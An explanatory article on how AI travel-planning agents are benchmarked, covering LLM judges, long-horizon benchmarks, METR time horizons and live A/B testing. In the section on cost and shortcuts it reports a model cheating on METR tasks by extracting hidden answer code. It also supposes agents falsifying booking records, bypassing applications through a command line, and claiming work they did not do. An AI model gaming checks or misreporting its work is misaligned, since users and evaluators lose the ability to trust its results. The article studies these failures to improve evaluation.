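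Averaging can hide a low comfort score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39 for comfort but 0.64 for soft preferences overall, because comfort is only one of the four groups. The experience score is also an average, so a plan rated 1 for physical comfort and 4 for everything else would average 3.4 and score 0.60, higher than any model in the test. A minimum for each dimension, like the one in EverydayBench, would prevent an exhausting plan from scoring so well.

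The team's published example shows other ways a workable plan can disappoint. A couple asks for a nature-focused four-day trip to Shenzhen. In the plan, they eat four of their six meals at the same duck porridge shop. On the last day, they arrive at the airport at 11:11 for a 17:00 flight. The schedule has plenty of rest, but few couples would want to spend their last afternoon waiting at an airport.

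### Whether a model can judge fatigue

A language model can recognise a tiring day from a description without ever having been tired. The judges in *Trip+* receive the traveller's profile and facts about each activity, such as its length and the time of day. From these they can predict that a 4-year-old will struggle on a day with an early start, a two-hour transfer and no rest.

The team ran three checks on the judges. It compared how each pair of judges ranked the 18 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The closest pair, Qwen and Gemini, reached 0.87. It also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a group of judges is as a whole, and got 0.83. Alpha rises with the number of judges. If the judges spread their scores equally widely, the formula is:

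alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is their average correlation. With four judges, an average correlation of only 0.55 gives an alpha of 0.83. The panel is therefore more dependable than any single judge, but both checks measure only whether the models' scores agree. If all four models overestimate how tiring museums are, their scores will be wrong even though they agree closely.

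In the third check, people reviewed 50 itineraries with 1,825 activities. They checked whether each score and the judge's reason for it fitted the plan, the profile and the rubric, and found 93% consistent. The errors included a low schedule score for an "early start" at 09:02 and outdoor visits for which the judge had ignored the weather.

That is good evidence that the judges apply the rubric as written, but much weaker evidence that they can predict fatigue. The reviewers hadn't taken the trips, and they saw the judge's score and explanation before deciding, which matters because a plausible explanation is easy to accept. A stronger test would have people rate the same days without seeing the judge's scores, and the best would ask travellers how tired they were each evening.

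The choice of judges may also affect the ranking. Qwen3.6-27B is both a judge and one of the models tested, and it came second for simulated experience, 0.002 behind GPT-5.4. Using the median of four judges limits the influence of any one of them, but with differences this small, even a slight bias could change the order.

The Trip+ paper acknowledges most of these limitations. It says that model judges can't capture real physical or emotional experience, that the simulation should never replace human feedback, and that the thresholds for soft preferences are rough design choices. Tourism research supports considering factors such as fatigue and weather, but not giving a relaxed traveller's plan full marks for three attractions and half marks for four.

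Within those limits, the simulation is useful for finding problems. A developer who reads that a simulated grandmother was exhausted by the third transfer can check that day's itinerary and judge whether the complaint is reasonable. The scores are not suitable for ranking models, because they differ too little and don't reflect real travellers closely enough.

### Turn four and longer memories

Suitability also depends on whether the planner keeps to what it learned earlier. In conversations where the traveller's needs change, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intent preservation fell to 0.71 by turn four, meaning its plans missed 29% of the older conditions that still applied. Trip+ concludes that the model begins to forget earlier requests.

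Intent preservation counts every older condition still in force, including those the plan never met, so forgetting is only one possible cause of failure. If the first plan for Lisbon is too rushed for a relaxed family and the fourth is equally rushed, the pace counts as a failure to preserve intent. Given the model's low scores for pace, this may explain a good part of the 29%. New requests can also make old ones harder to satisfy, for example when another attraction has to fit into the same day.

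A fairer measure of forgetting would count only the conditions that the previous plan had met. Evaluators could also give the model all the current conditions in one fresh message and compare the results, as Laban and Hayashi did with other tasks. If the model meets 90% of the conditions that way and 71% in conversation, the conversation accounts for the difference. If it meets only 73% in the fresh message, the main problem is planning.

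Unclear requests caused a sharper drop. In the five-turn conversations, the third turn can be ambiguous, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right kind of response only 78% of the time. It scored 0.41 on request fulfilment at that turn.

Trip+ also tests memory only over short conversations, because it has at most five turns and the agent can always see the profile. A travel assistant that a family uses for years might need to remember from a conversation last spring that the 9-year-old gets carsick. To test this, a benchmark could mention the carsickness once, add months of unrelated conversations and then ask for a trip with a winding coastal drive. It should also include preferences that the family has since dropped, such as a daily nap for the younger child, who is now 7, to check that the assistant no longer plans around them.

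### Stereotypes in the profiles

A profile can encourage a planner to treat everyone in a group alike. In *Trip+*, the "slow-paced senior traveler" always wants a relaxed trip and can be interested in local food, nature and culture, but not in shopping, art or amusement parks. Only the "friend group" profile can include an interest in amusement parks, so the two profiles with children cannot, even though many children enjoy these parks.

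The team says that it treats profiles as planning constraints rather than demographic stereotypes. This is partly true, because the agent can see preferences such as a relaxed pace rather than having to guess them from the traveller's age. But an agent that ignored the stated pace and assumed that all older people want a slow trip would score just as well on this profile. If, say, 80% of older travellers want a slow trip, that agent would be right about their pace every time in the benchmark but only 80% of the time in practice, and all of its mistakes would affect people who don't fit the stereotype.

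Travel-Sim builds similar assumptions into its simulation, since its stamina rules depend on whether the traveller is young or elderly and whether a family has a baby. TREK's lists of facilities for each type of traveller carry the same risk. Chaudhuri and colleagues left age, gender and education out of TripCraft's profiles to avoid biasing the models. This removes an obvious source of stereotypes, but also information that a good planner needs, such as a child's age.

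A better solution is to keep the information about travellers but vary how it is combined. A benchmark could include a 75-year-old who wants to see six sights a day and a 25-year-old who tires easily. It could also give the planner the same stated wishes with different ages and check that the plan changes only where age matters, such as in ticket prices. A planner would then lose marks for replacing a nightclub with a botanical garden because the traveller is older.

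### Where the truth about a preference comes from

Any score for personal fit compares the plan with some record of what the traveller wants. The possible sources support different conclusions:

| Source | Example for the Lisbon family | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented profile | "Relaxed pace, loves trains" | Whether the planner uses what it knows | Whether real families want this |
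| Stated wish | The parents ask for a pool | Whether the plan respects the request | What the parents forgot or misjudged |
| Past choices | They booked flats on their last three trips | What they tend to choose | Why they chose it |
| Verdict after the trip | "The second day was too long" | How well this plan worked for them | Whether another plan would have been better |

When a benchmark invents a traveller who likes trains, that preference is certain, and every planner is tested on the same person. UserBench's hidden preferences and most of the profiles in Trip+, TripCraft and Travel-Sim are invented. They are well suited to testing whether a planner takes a traveller's preferences into account. But a high score doesn't show that real travellers would enjoy the plans, because the invented traveller has no wishes beyond those in the profile.

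Stated wishes, such as the requests in ChinaTravel, come from real people, but people don't always know what they will enjoy. Parents may insist on a hotel with a pool and never use it. A benchmark based on stated wishes should credit the planner for including the pool, and perhaps also for pointing out that the hotel is an hour from the sights.

Past choices reveal things that people don't think to mention. However, a family that always books cheap flats may do so because it can't afford hotels, so a planner given a larger budget shouldn't assume that the family prefers flats. Many benchmarks also use other people's choices. The travel diaries in TravelEval show how many attractions a typical family visits, but a particular family can have good reasons to visit more or fewer. Similarly, the couples and families who vote in Arena-style comparisons can want different holidays. TripTailor's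 itineraries are even less closely tied to a particular traveller's preferences, because agencies designed them before the benchmark's travellers existed.

The traveller's verdict after the trip comes closest to what a personal-fit score is supposed to measure, but none of these five benchmarks uses it to score plans. *Trip+* recommends post-trip surveys, along with data on real choices, to set better thresholds. With enough answers, researchers could find out whether relaxed travellers start to complain at the fourth attraction. Even then, the verdict would depend on the weather, the children's moods and how the parents remember the trip a week later, as well as on the plan.

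## Measuring success over long tasks and changing conditions

The Lisbon family may approve a plan in April that suits them perfectly, then need a different one by June because the airline has cancelled their flight. An assistant that manages the trip until the family is home has a much longer job than one that only writes the itinerary.

Small errors add up over the many steps of a long task, as they do over the many facts in a single plan. The agent also has to stick to earlier constraints, such as a budget the parents mentioned once, weeks ago. Prices, opening hours and flight times change during the task, often without anyone telling the agent.

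The error rate may also rise during a long task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models without extended reasoning. Qwen3 with reasoning on stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. Agents can repair their mistakes but can also spoil correct work when told to reconsider it, so the paper recommends that evaluators count both the repairs and the spoiled work.

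### Scoring what the agent leaves behind

An agent can say "I've rebooked your flight" without having done it. State-based scoring therefore checks the records the agent leaves behind, such as bookings, payments, calendar entries and sent messages, rather than the agent's statements. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. A request to send a text message counts as complete only when the phone's message database contains the right message.

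τ-bench also inspects records, but its single stored outcome would not suit an open-ended trip. The designer can write conditions instead:

```
PASS if a confirmed flight takes all four travellers to Lisbon
    and it arrives on 3 June
    and all confirmed payments add up to 3,000 euros or less
```

The check can accept any airline and any departure time, but the designer still has to decide when to run it, because an agent's arrangements that are valid on 1 June can all be invalid by 3 June.

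### One cancelled flight, scored two ways

Suppose the airline cancels the family's outbound flight two days before departure. The booking record changes to "cancelled", but no message arrives. Agent A notices the same day, asks the parents and rebooks, but doesn't tell the hotel that the family will arrive after midnight. Agent B notices only on the morning of departure, buys new seats without asking and updates all the other arrangements correctly, while Agent C never notices the cancellation.

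| Check | When | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trip booked | April | 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cancellation noticed within a day | 2 June | 20 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Parents approve the new flight before payment | Before rebooking | 10 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Valid flight for all four | End | 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Hotel knows the new arrival time | End | 15 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
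| Calendar shows the new flight | End | 10 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Spending within 3,000 euros | Throughout | 15 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Score with partial credit | | 100 | 85 | 70 | 25 |

A test that checks only the final records and requires all of them to be right would pass B and fail the other two. Partial credit would rank A first. Neither ranking is obviously wrong. B was lucky to find four seats that morning, and a final check can't show whether a result came from luck or care. But A's score of 85 doesn't reflect the risk that the family will find out at midnight that the hotel has given their room away.

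C earns 25 points despite leaving the family without a flight, and stays within budget partly because it never bought the new seats. A benchmark that gives partial credit should therefore also report how often the whole trip worked, or set minimum scores, as EverydayBench does.

### VibeLifeBench and its silent changes

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, applies state-based scoring to tasks that span weeks of simulated time. It has 200 tasks in ten areas of everyday life, including travel, renting and renovation. The median task covers 29 days. All tasks share 22 mock services, such as email, banking, maps and flight booking, which offer 288 tools in total.

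A script moves each task forward through a median of 24 stages. User messages make up 30% of the 7,453 scripted events. Notifications and reports from outside services make up another 50%, and each of these gives the agent a turn to act. The remaining 1,483 events are silent. For example, a flight is delayed or a phishing email arrives, and the agent finds out only if it checks.

The median task has 58 weighted checks. Most test whether the agent did something when it was due. Others test conditions that apply throughout, such as a budget, or cover the records at the end. The score is the weight of the checks passed divided by the total weight, so a score of 30 means 30% of the available credit, not 30% of tasks completed. Each model attempted every task three times.

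| Model | Average score | Average of worst runs | Travel tasks | Stage checks passed, first third | Stage checks passed, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 23.8 | 41.0 | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 39.1 | 47.4% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 | 20.1 | 39.1 | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 | 20.3 | 37.7 | 46.8% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.4 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 45.9% | 32.3% |
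| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 33.6 | 42.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.1 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 42.6% | 27.4% |

Travel was one of the easier areas, but with only 20 travel tasks, the small gaps between the top five models there mean little.

Every model did worse late in the timeline. Forgetting is one possible cause, but later checks may also be harder or depend on work the agent failed to do earlier. The number of simulated days had almost no correlation with the score (0.02), so a longer calendar alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Starting an agent in the last third with all earlier work done correctly would help separate these causes.

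The published example is a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents. The father depends on insulin, the mother's passport is close to expiry, and the budget cannot exceed 60,000 yuan. The airline changes the aircraft without notice, so the model has to choose seats again. Later, a typhoon forecast for the Kansai region becomes near-certain, and the flight home leaves more than four hours late. The seven models repeatedly failed to choose new seats, save a backup plan for Kansai or keep a running total of spending.

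No run in *VibeLifeBench* passed the test of refusing a phishing email that asked for a visa fee, but this doesn't show that any agent paid. The most heavily weighted checks usually require a lasting record, such as a note or a calendar entry, so a refusal that appears only in a chat reply may not count. Across the benchmark, runs almost never passed the checks that require such records, even though the models wrote many notes. The low scores therefore partly reflect how strictly the checks define good record-keeping. *VibeLifeBench* doesn't give a score for a competent human assistant, which would show how large this effect is.

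Long scripts are also hard to write without errors. In the Japan task, travellers need six months left on their passports when they enter the country, and the visa service rejects the mother's, which expires on 8 November. But the 20-day trip ends on 16 May, so it begins in late April, when her passport still has more than six months left. An agent that calculated this correctly would disagree with the visa service.

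The benchmark tests only part of what its team calls proactivity. The agent acts when an event gives it a turn, and the script includes check-ins during quiet periods, so the agent has to choose what to check but doesn't have to schedule its own turns. A real assistant may need to set itself a reminder to check the flight the night before departure.

### TRIP-Bench and travellers who change their minds

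The traveller can change the task as much as the airline can. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this, using a simulated user who adds, changes and withdraws requests over up to 15 turns. The agent has 18 tools and an expanded version of the TripTailor data on 40 Chinese cities, and a long conversation can take more than 150 tool calls.

A program checks the final plan against 4 rules of basic feasibility, 8 rules of sound planning and everything the user has asked for. The strict score allows no violations. The loose score still requires a feasible plan, but allows two planning faults and one missed request. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did best:

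| Tasks | What the simulated user does | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Makes 2 to 6 requests, with simple changes | 66% | 49% |
| Medium | Makes 7 to 10 requests, with corrections and questions | 55% | 13% |
| Hard, long | Makes many small changes over more turns | 44% | 14% |
| Hard, impossible | Asks for things that can't be done, then withdraws them | 18% | 0% |
| Hard, ambiguous | Hints at wishes and explains them only after a question or an error | 20% | 0% |
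| Hard, two plans | Switches between two itineraries or merges them | 36% | 10% |
| All | | 45% | 18.5% |

In the last kind of task, the Lisbon parents might develop a beach version and a museum version of their trip, then ask for the hotel from one and Tuesday's plans from the other. No model tested met the strict standard on any task with impossible or ambiguous requests.

The strict standard is severe because a hard task has 11 to 14 requests on top of the 12 general rules. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each condition, independent of the others, it would pass only 26% to 31% of such tasks. The loose standard is too lenient because it lets an agent miss any one request, whether for a preferred cuisine or a wheelchair-accessible room.

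*TRIP-Bench* also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with all of a task's requests in a single message. The model met the loose standard on 46.3% of tasks this way, and on 40.0% when the requests came over a conversation. The conversation figure fell to 31.3% when the simulated user stopped pointing out mistakes. An agent's success in a long conversation can therefore depend on the user catching its errors, which real users may not do. Because the benchmark counts all missed requests together, its scores can't show whether an agent dropped an old request or ignored a new one.

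### Repairing a disrupted trip

If a museum closes for a day, most families want to change that day's plan and keep the rest of the trip. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving a model a finished itinerary and a disruption. Its 1,000 cases build on TripCraft, and a disruption may affect one activity, one day or the whole trip. Half the travellers accept changes easily, and the other half want as few as possible.

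Responsiveness is the share of plans that deal with the disruption. The team also applies TravelPlanner's constraints to the revised plan:

| Model | Responsiveness, 3 / 5 / 7 days | All constraints met, 3 / 5 / 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% / 81.8% / 79.8% | 29.4% / 42.0% / 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7% / 82.0% / 88.7% | 30.0% / 29.1% / 16.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 75.9% / 50.3% / 100% | 18.3% / 5.9% / 3.1% |

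Phi-4-mini responded to every disruption in the seven-day trips, but only 3.1% of its plans met all the constraints. Responsiveness alone is therefore a poor measure of a repair. In the version published in July 2026, Karmakar and colleagues conclude that models handle disruptions less well as trips get longer. But only GPT-4o declines steadily among these three models, all of which are old.

Three further scores measure how much the revised plan differs from the original in theme, access to transport and order of stops. For the order, the formula is:

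change = edits needed to turn one list of stops into the other ÷ length of the longer list

Replacing one stop out of ten is a 10% change. Lower scores are better, but an agent that ignores the disruption and returns the original plan gets a perfect 0 on all three measures. The scores therefore make sense only for plans that have resolved the disruption.

Three experts who read 100 revised plans found faults that the formulas can miss. In one plan, an 18:00 visit to underground gardens was impractical because it would be dark, but the planner replaced it with a zoo visit even later, at 19:30. In other cases, the planner had the travellers leave earlier but did not reschedule the activities that followed.

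*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) uses a cleaner design, based on TREK, to compare three ways of revising a plan on 500 trips with one disruption and 200 with several at once. In 125 of the single-disruption trips, the traveller insists on a hotel that is no longer available, so no valid repair exists. The benchmark separately scores repair success, how much of the accepted plan survives and how much computation the revision takes, so an unchanged plan can't pass as a good repair.

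### One person's records in seventeen applications

*MyPCBench* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, recreates the records that a trip leaves in different applications. It uses a Linux desktop with 17 web applications, all logged in as Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the television series *The Office*. His trip to Philadelphia has produced a booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages. In one task, he has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados about four weeks apart and asks whether his credit card balance will cover both.

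The 184 tasks come from requests that users of the personal agent OpenClaw posted online. Each has a rubric of 3 to 13 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judges every point from the agent's actions and screenshots. This method can miss things that a direct check of the databases would find, but it can also grade answers that don't change any record.

| Model | All rubric points met | Average share of points met |
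|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.9% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 10.3% | 39.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.3% | 20.2% |

Tasks that span more applications are harder. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 66% of the tasks that used one application and 36% of those that used seven or more. GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from 41% to 0%. The most common failures were skipping a required application and declaring the task finished too soon.

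The comparison between companies is less reliable because the Claude models had a command line and a file editor, which come with Anthropic's computer-use tools, while the GPT and Qwen models had to work through the screen. Some of Claude's lead may come from those extra tools, although in some of its failures it used the command line to bypass the visible application.

### METR's time horizon

These benchmarks measure task length in days, turns or applications, so their scores are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it by how long a person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent usually works much faster than a person, so one with a two-hour horizon may spend less than two hours on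 a two-hour task.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results. In terms of human time *t*, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length *t* at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, which makes *b* about 1.37. On the same curve, the agent would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about 6 minutes or less. Few families would accept a 50% chance that their flight doesn't exist, so the shorter 80% and 95% horizons matter more for bookings.

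*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This would happen if the agent were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work. With a half-life of 55 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 18 minutes, close to the measured 20.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 110 minutes with o3. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that the model can't do, and the human completion times for many of the longest tasks are only estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview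 in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

METR has since relied more on other evidence. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR judged the model to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task about speeding up the training of a small model and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

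### A time horizon for travel

METR's method doesn't transfer easily to travel planning, so it can't readily support a claim such as "this agent can handle trips of up to ten days". It assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and this is often false in travel. Students needed about 12 minutes to write a TravelPlanner itinerary, yet GPT-4-Turbo passed only 0.6% of those tasks. Sorting thousands of hotels by price would take a person days and a program less than a second.

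Even for software, the time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Many travel chores, such as changing a booking, probably fall in the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes.

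Looking after a trip for a month takes less than a month of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, checking a flight every morning for 30 days is a one-minute task done 30 times. The hard part is remembering to check, which adds nothing to the time the task takes a person.

The method also requires each attempt to be scored as a success or a failure. For a trip, someone has to choose the pass mark. GPT-5.2's success rate in *TRIP-Bench* is 45% or 18.5% depending on that choice, and any time horizon would also depend on it. METR reports that agents do substantially worse on the kind of work it tests when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests, and it expects horizons to differ widely between fields. A travel version would also need new measurements of how long the tasks take people, and *BRIDGE*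 (2026) warns that existing shortcuts for estimating these times become less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

The curve could still be useful if testers measured task length by the number of disruptions. They could give an agent the same trip with one, two, four and eight disruptions and find the number at which half of the trips still meet every hard constraint. That figure would be meaningful to travellers, and testers would not have to time how long a person takes. The disruptions would have to be of similar difficulty, since one typhoon can disrupt a trip more than eight closed cafés.

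### Cost, shortcuts and mock services

Long tests are expensive and slow. Claude Opus 5 read an average of 30.2 million tokens, or pieces of text, in each VibeLifeBench run, including text it had already read. At that rate, three runs of 200 tasks use about 18 billion tokens for one model. In *TRIP-Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within five points of GPT-5.2 on the loose score at roughly a tenth of the cost, about 25 cents per task. A benchmark that reports only the score would hide the difference in cost. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review suspicious runs.

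Those reviews matter because an agent can satisfy a checker without doing the task. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with detected cheating.

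A travel agent program could similarly change a booking's status to "confirmed" without buying a ticket, or leave a payment out of the spending record. VibeLifeBench makes this harder by reading the services directly and requiring many checks to compute a value instead of searching for a keyword. A stronger safeguard would compare separate records, so that a confirmed flight needs a matching bank charge and a ticket number from the airline.

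Some shortcuts are harder to classify. When a Claude model in *MyPCBench* sends a command straight to an application's server, it may achieve what the user wanted. But a real bank or airline's security measures would probably block the same command, so success in the mock version would be weak evidence that the agent could do the task on the real site.

Mock services leave out other obstacles too. MyPCBench excluded requests such as phoning someone's mother, but phoning the hotel may be the only way to keep a room after midnight. VibeLifeBench's services run offline and change only through the script and the agent's own actions. After a real typhoon, thousands of other passengers try to book the same seats, so a seat the agent found a minute ago may be gone.

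## Measuring results with real users

Mock services have no real travellers, so only real use can show whether people book a plan, keep the booking, change half of the plan or wish they had gone somewhere else.

Real use also shows what people ask for. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests made in one month to a planner run by the travel company Trip.com. Only 22.4% of users ticked boxes for detailed preferences. Another 39.3% gave little more than a destination and a number of days, and 38.3% described what they wanted in their own words. Qu and colleagues argue that benchmarks like TravelPlanner are designed for the first group. The mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest, because users who write in their own words can also state a budget or a date.

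### Randomising travellers between two planners

The standard live test is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns each user to its current system (A) or a new one (B) and compares what the two groups do. Without random assignment, B might look better only because more of its users arrived during the summer holidays. These tests typically last weeks, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to programs that choose which products, films or hotels to show each person.

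Suppose a booking site tests two trip planners:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Travellers who book | 400 | 460 |
| Booking rate | 4.0% | 4.6% |

B leads by 0.6 percentage points. With booking rates *p* and group sizes *n*, the 95% margin of error on that lead is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B) = 0.56 points

The true lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.16 points. B is probably better, but it could increase bookings by as little as 1% or as much as 29%.

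Most improvements are much smaller than this. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) calls a 0.2% increase in the number of guests who book "very significant and difficult to achieve". An increase of that size would raise a 4% booking rate to 4.008%, and the site would need about 94 million travellers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Companies therefore use offline tests to discard most candidates and test only a few on customers. This also limits how many people get a worse service during a trial, a risk that *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) mentions.

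A better test design can reduce the number of visitors needed. If two planners recommend the same hotel to 90% of travellers, a 10% rise in bookings among the remaining travellers raises total bookings by only 1%. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper from Booking.com, describes a test that counts only the cases in which two models disagree. In this example, that test would need about a tenth as many visitors to the site.

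### What clicks and bookings reward

Clicks are plentiful, so tests that count them give quick results. *Where to Go on Your Next Trip?* (2015) reports a randomised test of destination recommendations at Booking.com in which a session counted as a "conversion" if the user clicked at least one result. Clicks are a reasonable measure of whether people found something to explore, but they don't show whether anyone travelled to a recommended destination.

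Airbnb found that users can show more interest in listings without booking more. In *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018), Haldar, Abdool and colleagues describe training a model to predict both bookings and long views of a listing's page, because the two were correlated. In the live test, long views rose by a large margin but bookings did not change. The team looked at listings with many long views and few bookings, and found expensive homes, long descriptions that were hard to follow, and places so unusual that people may have been reading for fun.

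A booking is better evidence because it costs the traveller money, but a planner can win bookings by pressuring travellers or withholding information. It could tell the Lisbon parents that only one room is left, or fail to mention the steep walk to the hotel. Good advice can also reduce bookings. If the planner advised the parents to wait a week for cheaper flights, it would lose a booking.

Airbnb's main measure in the 2024 paper leaves out guests who cancel, so it excludes some who regret their booking. But it leaves them out only if they cancel during the experiment. If the test ends in June, a family that books in June and cancels in August still counts as a success, and so does one that regrets a booking it can't cancel.

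Speed affects bookings too. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, the conversion rate fell by about 0.5%. A planner that takes longer because it checks every museum's opening hours could lose customers before they see the result.

### Twice as many accepted itineraries

Qu and colleagues also compared two complete trip planners in live use. The older one used an unnamed closed commercial model. The new one used Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model they had trained to write plans that score well on their own rules.

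| | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Itineraries generated | 425,784 | 113,783 |
| Accepted by the user | 7.35% | 16.1% |
| Accepted, among plans that met the stated constraints | 18.9% | 32.6% |

The acceptance rate more than doubled, and chance is not a plausible explanation with so many itineraries. But the account of the test omits how the company assigned users to the models. If the new model ran in different countries or a different season, that could explain part of the gap.

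In the offline tests, by contrast, travel experts had almost no preference between the new model's plans and GPT-5.4's, choosing GPT-5.4's 47.7% of the time for minimal requests and 51.3% for free-form ones. The live and offline results are compatible, because the older live model may not have been GPT-5.4 and the experts saw only plans that had passed basic checks. Real users also see broken plans, and they have to wait while the model responds. In the offline tests, the new model took about 15 seconds to answer a minimal request and GPT-5.4 took 25. The live gain could therefore come from fewer errors and shorter waits as much as from better holidays.

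Even with the new model, users accepted only about one itinerary in six. Some users may have taken ideas from a plan and booked elsewhere, which an acceptance rate would not capture.

### Logs of what people chose from

Developers of recommender systems faced these problems long before developers of AI trip planners did. They usually test a new system on a log of past choices. Airbnb's offline score, for example, is higher when a model ranks the listing the guest booked near the top, and it treats every other listing as irrelevant.

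However, a guest can book only what the site shows. Suppose the old system never showed the Lisbon family an apartment with a kitchen and a lift. Even if they would have preferred it, the log records a different booking, so a new system that puts the apartment first loses marks. This is again a fixed-answer test, and the old system influenced the stored answer. Haldar and colleagues read the logs themselves and found it hard to guess which listing a guest had booked, because the choice depended on a budget and tastes that the logs mostly did not record.

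Two models with similar offline scores can also behave differently. Some of Airbnb's experimental models scored about as well as the main one on the test data but moved quite different listings up the page.

*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews studies that compared offline accuracy with results from users. In most of them, the most accurate model offline was not the most successful one live. The review says each business has to check whether offline scores predict its own results, but it does not dismiss the scores. A higher score may not predict better results if the model is already good enough for its job. *Learning to Match* (2018) notes that how a website uses a model often matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

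### Reweighting by the probability of display

A partial remedy is to give more weight to the logged choices that the new system would have offered more often. For *n* visits, the estimate is:

estimated booking rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *r* × (*p*_new ÷ *p*_old)

Here *r* is 1 if the traveller booked and 0 if not, *p*_old is the probability with which the old system showed that option, and *p*_new is the probability with which the new one would show it. Suppose a site has logged 1,000 visits, with one of two hotels shown each time:

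| Hotel | Old system shows it | New system would show it | Bookings in the log | Weight | Reweighted bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the tram | 80% | 20% | 40 out of 800 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Near the castle | 20% | 80% | 20 out of 200 | 4 | 80 |

The old system's booking rate was 6% (60 out of 1,000), and the new system's is estimated at 9% (90 out of 1,000). Making this estimate didn't require any customer to try the new system. But 80 of the 90 estimated bookings come from only 20 real ones. If five more families had happened to book the castle hotel, the estimate would have been 11%.

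The method fails when the new system recommends something the old one never showed. Suppose the new system shows the castle hotel half the time and the apartment the other half. The castle bookings get a weight of 2.5, which gives an estimated booking rate of 5%. The apartment never appears in the log, so the formula counts its bookings as zero. If 14% of families shown the apartment would book it, the true rate is 12%.

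This kind of test works best when there are few options and they are sometimes shown at random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) measured three recommenders both offline and live. Some visitors to a news service saw randomly chosen articles, and the team used the log of those visits to estimate how often people would click on each recommender's choices. It also ran all three recommenders live over the same period. The ratio of estimated to live click rate was similar for each, so the offline test ranked them correctly.

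Commercial systems can use their ordinary logs if they record the probability of each item being displayed. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) used such logs from 39 live tests, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations, to compare offline estimates with the measured changes in a click-based score.

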